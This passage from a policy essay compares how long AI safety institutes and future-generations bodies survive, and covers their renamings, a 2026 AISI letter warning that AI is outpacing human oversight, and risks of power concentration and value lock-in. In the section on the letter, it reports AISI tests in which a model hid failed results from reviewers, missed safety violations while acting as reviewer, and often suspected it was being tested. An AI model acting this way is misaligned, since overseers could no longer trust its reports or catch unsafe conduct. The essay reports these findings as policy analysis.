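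The episode is a warning for AISI and CAISI. The office's technical reputation did not save it, because even legislators who valued its studies could decide that a budget cut mattered more.

### Counting the closures

A simple way to estimate durability is to divide the number of closures by the number of years the institutions have operated. Jones and colleagues give dates for six bodies, including two with a looser connection to future generations, Scotland's Futures Forum and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures. The counting rules here are:

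- Each body's life is its closing year minus its opening year, or 2026 minus its opening year if it is still open.
- A body with no reported closure counts as open.
- Israel's commission closed in 2006, when the post fell vacant.
- Hungary's demotion in 2012 counts as a closure.

Finland contributes 33 years, Scotland 21, Singapore 17, Wales 10, Israel 5 and Hungary 4. That makes two closures in 90 years, a closure rate of about 2.2% a year. The total excludes Malta because it is hard to tell in which years anyone was doing the job. Including all 14 years since Malta's law passed would lower the rate to 1.9%.

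Eight members of the international network of AI safety institutes had opened an institute or an equivalent body by early 2025. Britain and the United States count for three years each, the EU, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea for two each, and France for one. The total is 17 years, with no closures.

The institutes have had no closures in 17 years, but their closure rate could still be as high as about 18% a year. If institutes close at a steady rate r, the chance of seeing no closures in n years is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record is about 3/n, which is 3/17 for the institutes.

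| What is counted | Years | Closures | Rate per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six bodies | 90 | 2 | 2.2% | 0.3% to 8% |
| Only Finland, Hungary, Israel and Wales | 52 | 2 | 3.8% | 0.5% to 14% |
| All six, with Hungary still open | 104 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.02% to 5% |
| Eight technical institutes | 17 | 0 | 0% | up to 18% |

At a closure rate of 2.2% a year, a body has an 80% chance of lasting ten years and about a 33% chance of lasting fifty. But given the range for all six bodies, the chance of lasting fifty years could be anywhere from 2% to 87%. The institutes' record is consistent with anything from none of them closing in the next decade to five out of six closing.

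The figures therefore don't establish whether AI safety institutes or future-generations bodies are more durable. If none of the eight institutes closed, it would take about 15 more years for the upper bound on their closure rate to fall to the 2.2% estimated for the future-generations bodies.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat each year as an independent test. Threats tend to cluster, and Jones and colleagues found that bodies for future generations usually face a challenge within an election cycle of their creation. A quiet year under the government that founded an institute is therefore weak evidence that it will last, much weaker than surviving a change of party.

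The institutes also depend on one another. They share methods and software, deal with the same few American companies, and in several cases were founded because Britain and the United States already had one. If the United States abandoned testing altogether, others might follow. In the extreme case that all eight would survive or close together, they provide three years of evidence instead of 17, and the upper bound becomes one closure a year, which is too high to be of much use to a government.

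The choice of cases also affects the rates. Adding the Sustainable Development Commission, which opened in 2000, would raise the first rate to 3%. Adding the Office of Technology Assessment to the technical family would give one closure in 40 years, or 2.5%, close to the rate for the other family. But the office is well known partly because it closed, so including it without looking for similar offices that survived would bias the estimate.

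### When the name outlives the work

Which institutions count as lasting also depends on what has to survive. The Office of Technology Assessment still exists in American law but does no work, and Israel's commissioner did none from 2006 to 2010, though the post still existed in law. Hungary's deputy still does part of the old job, and AISI has kept testing models under a new name.

CAISI is harder to classify because it still tests models, but officials told it in June 2026 to pause its public reports. If a guardian's main job is to warn the public, that was at least a temporary closure. Counting it would give the institutes one closure in 17 years, or 6% a year, although no office shut.

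Whether an institution can still do the work that made it worth having is a better test of its survival than whether it still exists in name. For the Welsh commissioner, that work might be publishing a critical review of a government decision. For AISI, it would be testing a new model before release and reporting the results to ministers. Researchers could check each year whether each body had done this work, and would notice a decline long before any formal abolition.

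### Do strong powers shorten an office's life?

Jones and colleagues think reformers face a dilemma, because politicians quickly abolish offices with real power and tolerate those too weak to change much. Their six cases fit this pattern. The two offices with the strongest powers, in Israel and Hungary, closed, and the four weaker ones survived. If two of the six had closed at random, there would have been a 1 in 15 chance of it being those two.

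The pattern of strong offices closing while weak ones survive is less impressive than it looks. If Wales counted as a third strong office, as one reading of the 2015 Act implies, the probability that both closures fell on strong offices by chance would rise to one in five. Two weak bodies, the Sustainable Development Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment, also closed. So there is some evidence that strong offices are in danger, but weak ones are not safe either.

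The Israeli debate also casts doubt on the idea that formal power was the problem. Shoham had rarely used his power of delay, and by 2010 he was offering to give it up. Levin still wanted to abolish the office because a respected official who took public positions could embarrass elected politicians. An office with no formal powers can do the same if people listen to it. On this account, a guardian's influence puts it at risk of being abolished, but it can't give up that influence without becoming useless.

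Some powerful watchdogs do last. Shoham reminded the committee that nobody would abolish Israel's state comptroller for being inconvenient. The comptroller has audited the government since 1949 and is protected by a Basic Law, one of the laws that serve as Israel's constitution. Voters can also see the benefit now when the comptroller catches waste and corruption, whereas most of the people a future-generations commissioner serves haven't been born. Strong powers are probably most dangerous to an office that is new and that few living people would miss.

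### How long a guardian against AI needs to last

A guardian for nuclear waste has to last for a very long time because the waste does. With AI, the critical period might last only a few years, if the greatest danger comes while developers are first building systems that people can't reliably control. An office that helped the world through that period and then closed in 2040 would have done its job.

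The trade-off between power and durability depends on the time horizon. The strong offices in Israel and Hungary both closed, after a combined nine years of operation, which is a closure rate of 22% a year. Suppose a strong guardian against AI faced the same rate and a weak one faced 1%. Over the next five years, the strong guardian would operate for an expected 3.0 years and the weak one for 4.9, so the strong one would do more good overall if it was at least 1.6 times as effective per year of operation. Over fifty years, the expected totals are 4.5 and 39 years, so it would have to be nearly nine times as effective.

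The closure rates are guesses based on very few cases, but the comparison holds as long as strong offices close sooner than weak ones. A government that expects the danger to peak soon should worry more about whether the office can stop an AI release in 2028 than about whether politicians will still tolerate the office in 2060.

Nobody knows when the danger will peak, though, and an institution that closes just before then is little use. Someone would also have to keep watching for slower harms, such as a growing concentration of power, after the most dangerous years.

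A government could give an institution a temporary power to block AI releases and a permanent duty to report on long-term effects. The blocking power could expire after ten years unless legislators vote to renew it, since they may accept a strong power more easily if it is temporary. The reporting duty could be permanent because it threatens fewer people. The renewal vote should not fall just after an election, when new majorities have found it easiest to close institutions their predecessors created.

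## Who speaks for interests beyond the near term

A permanent duty to report on the long term is worth little if the people who hold it keep quiet when it matters. Whether a body speaks for the long run depends on:

- whether its mandate names later generations or a long horizon
- whether it can publish on its own initiative
- whether it can contradict government policy
- whether it has ever done so

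A body's record matters most, because it can have every legal freedom and never use it. Its mandate matters less, since a body with no duty to future people can still save them from a disaster. A missing mandate is a bigger problem with slow dangers, because then nobody has the job of drawing attention to them.

| Body | Mandate covers the long run | Can publish on its own initiative | Can contradict the government | Has done so |
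|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Not explicitly | Yes, unless ministers object | No protected right | No clear public case |
| CAISI | No | Only within limits since June 2026 | No protected right | No known case |
| Welsh commissioner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the M4; no known case on frontier AI |
| Finland's committee | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the governing parties usually have a majority | No known case on frontier AI |
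| EU commissioner for intergenerational fairness | Yes | Within the Commission's agreed policy | No, he belongs to the executive | No known case |

### What the renamings changed

Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the first institutes in 2024 and found that all of them concentrated on safety. Iyer reported that they expected a second wave, especially in developing countries, to give more weight to innovation. Within months, the two oldest institutes were also shifting toward innovation.

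Peter Kyle announced the British institute's change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The government wanted AISI to concentrate on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gave AISI a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that AISI's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with the creation of the new team.

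Critics saw a turn to near-term security, because nearly everything on the government's list is something a criminal or a hostile state could do with AI now. Loss of control may have no human culprit, so it fits badly into a policy about stopping bad people. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected particularly to leaving out bias. Bias is also a long-term problem, because a biased system that makes official decisions for decades can do lasting harm.

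AISI's work on loss of control continued much as before. It published its self-replication tests two months after the name change, launched the Alignment Project that summer, and agreed in December to study with Google DeepMind how to monitor a model's reasoning. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still described its goal as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". The British renaming seems to have added crime to the agenda and removed bias, but kept the work on loss of control, the gravest long-term danger.

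The American change went further. In a June 2025 statement, Howard Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad. That job makes it hard for CAISI to tell foreign governments that they need stricter rules. Focusing on demonstrable risks is also a poor way to prevent irreversible harm, because a risk may not be fully demonstrated until the disaster happens. CAISI still does some relevant work, such as looking for ways to hijack AI agents, but it seems to have published much less than AISI on models that act against their developers' wishes.

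The centre's latest name may make a warning even harder to give. People who worry about loss of control have long used "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans, but the administration now uses it for AI of any kind. That leaves CAISI without a plain word for the AI those people fear. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a briefing on 13 November about a nationwide halt to flights. A reporter asked whether AI might be to blame, and Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." Hendrix thought Mullin might have been joking.

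### The letter of 29 November

AISI's director and its director of research warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter dated 29 November 2026 that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

Their reasoning starts from the fact that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and from evidence that this is speeding up development. Faisal (2026) gives two figures for the extent of this in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. OpenAI estimated that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding share-based pay. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. AI's part in the work is clearly no longer marginal,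 but neither figure shows how much sooner the next model will arrive.

AISI's tests also show AI abilities growing faster. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the strongest models released since February are improving on cyber tasks even faster than AISI's revised estimate from that month.

Methods for controlling AI models have not kept up with the models' capabilities. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Faisal reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model was the reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. The reasoning may have made bad conduct look justified. In 85% of runs, the model suspected that it was in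 a test.

Together, these findings suggest a plausible way for people to lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. As AI systems do more of the research, development speeds up and leaves less time to assess each model. Developers then also need AI to help with the checking, but the AI reviewers are unreliable and the models often notice when someone is testing them.

De Zoete and Burnikell introduced their conclusion with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", a phrase that Self (2026) quotes in full in *Burnham*. They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is a weaker claim than saying the techniques will fail. The current ones might still work, or somebody might invent better methods in time.

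Their most important point for the design of a guardian is that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a government that waits for proof will get it too late to act on it, and telling CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks is close to telling it to wait.

The letter is good evidence that a technical institute can warn about something larger than the next product launch, but weaker evidence that it is independent. Burnham asked AISI to publish it on the afternoon of 30 November, the day he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He had already spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. The timing suggests that the letter was partly meant to support an announcement he already had in mind. That doesn't make it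 insincere, but AISI has yet to show that it can issue such a warning against the wishes of ministers, who control what it publishes.

The letter conflicted with what the government had said earlier in the autumn, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, claimed at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but the risk of a lawsuit does not amount to a ban. Even if Narayan were right, a model built abroad can do harm in Britain, so his reassurance doesn't address the danger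 that de Zoete and Burnikell described.

### What Burnham did about it

The day after the letter was written, Prime Minister Burnham read its conclusion aloud to MPs, according to The Straits Times. He added that it was not "all doom". Few commissioners for future generations have had a prime minister repeat their argument to parliament so quickly.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept:

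- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes its leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" along these lines at their November summit. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other governments.

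The compact is a slow response to a warning about how quickly AI is advancing. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow nearly sixfold in the year before the summit. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long, but he announced no law to make testing compulsory. In the autumn Narayan had said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The bill Burnham promised to pass covers the cyber defences of essential services, data centres and IT suppliers. His government's firmest commitments at home were therefore about near-term security, and it left control mostly to diplomacy.

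The diplomacy may also fail. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic. But Burnham's plans are only days old, and a compact without American support might still give other countries a common set of tests to demand.

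### What the future-generations bodies have said about AI

The future-generations bodies have the mandates that AISI lacks, but they have said very little about advanced AI. A web search of news, official sites and policy research in early December 2026 found no statement about frontier models or loss of control from the Welsh commissioner or Finland's committee. The search did not cover their full archives and may have missed something, but it would probably have found a prominent warning.

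The Welsh office and Finland's committee have both touched on AI. In 2021 the Welsh office helped to publish research on inequality in the future of work, including the effects of automation. That year Finland's committee questioned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, about poverty and unemployment at a hearing. The hearing drew some attention to the committee and let its members see the technology for themselves, but it was more a demonstration than an inquiry into danger. No public evidence connects either effort to a later government decision about frontier AI.

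The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales has a fair reason for not addressing frontier AI models, since Westminster controls most of the relevant policy. That reason doesn't apply to Finland's Committee for the Future, whose remit includes technology, but its tiny staff may explain why it hasn't addressed them either.

In September 2024, all 193 member states of the United Nations adopted a Pact for the Future with two annexes, the Declaration on Future Generations and a Global Digital Compact. Better international governance of AI is one of the digital compact's five objectives. Six months later, nobody had tried to reconcile the two annexes, according to Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo (2025) in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a policy brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Their brief is much more specific than the UN's own work on future generations.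 They warned that short-sighted decisions about AI could concentrate power in a few hands and might even threaten the existence of future generations. They proposed a Global AI Foresight Network to connect the UN's thinking on AI with its thinking on future generations.

UN members have since acted on AI through the Global Digital Compact rather than the Declaration on Future Generations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments on how to govern it. People who care about later generations can quote the Declaration in those meetings, but no one there has the job under it of speaking for those generations.

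The European Union has a similar split. Yusuf and colleagues describe a proposal for an EU commissioner for future generations with legislative powers, who could intervene when a decision compromised later generations' interests. Glenn Micallef, the commissioner whose role comes closest, has no such powers. His portfolio also includes culture, and the Commission's 2025 culture strategy promised a plan for AI in the creative industries, which is a real concern for working artists but a minor one for future generations. The AI Act, the EU's strongest protection against long-run harm from AI, is another commissioner's responsibility.

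The bodies entitled to speak for future generations have mostly not done so on AI, and the clearest warning in 2026 came from an institute that nobody had asked to represent those generations. Sophie Howe's stand on the M4 shows that a commissioner can contradict a government in public, but her successor and his counterparts have yet to do anything comparable on AI.

### Where security and the long run agree

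Nobody gave AISI a mandate for the future. One argument is that this doesn't matter, because a catastrophe would kill or ruin people alive today first. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. But Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation brought the issue to public attention, thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right, nearly every voter in Britain is a potential victim, and an ordinary security policy should cover them.

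A safety measure could be worth far more than AISI's annual budget even if only people alive today are counted. Suppose a measure cut the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in Britain by one in 100,000. With a population of about 69 million, it would save about 690 lives on average. British transport planners value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the measure would be worth about £1.4 billion, more than 20 times AISI's budget for 2025/26. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have made the same kind of argument about catastrophic risks in general.

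If governments spend too little on preventing catastrophe mainly because they neglect the interests of people who can already vote, they need a representative for future generations less than they need better information and a sense of urgency, both of which AISI can supply.

The interests of living people and future generations still conflict over measures that reduce the risk only slightly for their cost. A measure that cut the risk by one in 100 million would be worth about £1.4 million to living Britons. If it cost £10 million, a government that counted only their interests would reject it, but one that also counted the generations who would otherwise never exist might well pay for it. The example is artificial because no one can measure risks this small, but the same disagreement would arise over how long to delay a useful model for a little extra safety, and a guardian with a long horizon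 would accept a longer delay.

This is a difference of degree. The Welsh commissioner and the head of AISI should give the same answer on whether to fix a flawed safeguard that lets people use a model to help make a pathogen, or whether to protect a model from theft.

### Concentrated power

Security can also conflict with long-term interests. The safest way to handle a model that can break into computer networks is to let very few people use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI at first did with GPT-5.6. Both decisions made sense as security measures, but if such limits became permanent, a few companies and one government would have abilities that nobody else could match or even inspect.

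Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI doesn't specify which humans. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could remove this check by replacing those people with systems that obey. AISI could test such a system and have no failure to report, because the system did exactly what its operators told it to.

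Burnham came closer to the problem when he said that elected governments should shape AI's future. That would stop a company from taking charge, but not an elected leader who used AI to guarantee winning every later election. The standards that AISI publishes before the Miami meeting could address this, for example by requiring a developer to show that no single official or executive can secretly change whose instructions a model follows. A tester could check this, so an institute could address at least part of the problem.

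### Values that later generations can't change

English law treated sex between men as a crime until 1967. Parliament changed the law only after enough judges, officials and voters had come to oppose it. If AI systems trained on the attitudes of 1950 had advised ministers and taught children, fewer people might have come to oppose the law, and it might have lasted much longer.

Developers have a good security reason to make a model's values hard to alter, because a thief or hostile state could otherwise turn the model against the people it serves. The same protection could stop a later generation from correcting a mistake in those values. An institute that tests for tampering would count the model's resistance as a success, but a trustee of the kind Dennis Thompson proposed would ask who will be allowed to change the model in 2060 and whether the people it affects will have any say.

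This danger is more speculative than a jailbreak. Companies replace their models often and can revise the values each time, and competition between developers should leave people some choice. The danger would become serious if one model's descendants ran much of a country's government and replacing them would be very disruptive, and by then it would be late to start discussing it.

### Slow loss of human agency

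People might also lose control little by little, without a catastrophe or anyone intending harm. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that governments and companies treat people well partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, they will need people less, and people's influence may shrink. Critics can reply that people will still have the vote, and that pensioners already do quite well in democracies without working. That reply depends on whether voters can still form their own views and officials can still act on them.

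In a study published in *Science*, AISI researchers and their colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade made it more persuasive than personalising its arguments to each listener did, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make models less accurate. AISI also surveyed the British public and found that about a third had used AI for emotional support within a year. An institute concerned only with weapons and hackers would have had no reason to do either study, so critics of the 2025 renaming somewhat overstated how narrow AISI had become.

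Measuring a trend is still different from objecting to it. Suppose a council replaces its planning staff with an AI system. The council saves money, residents get quicker decisions, and the system passes every security test. Twenty years later, nobody at the council knows how to judge a planning application, so residents who dislike the system's decisions can elect new councillors, but those councillors can't offer a different kind of decision. Every step suited the people alive at the time, and no minister had a reason to ask AISI for a warning.

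The Welsh commissioner could take this up without seeing a secret model. In a formal review, the commissioner could ask a public body which decisions it has handed to AI, whether its staff could take them back within a year, and what doing so would cost.
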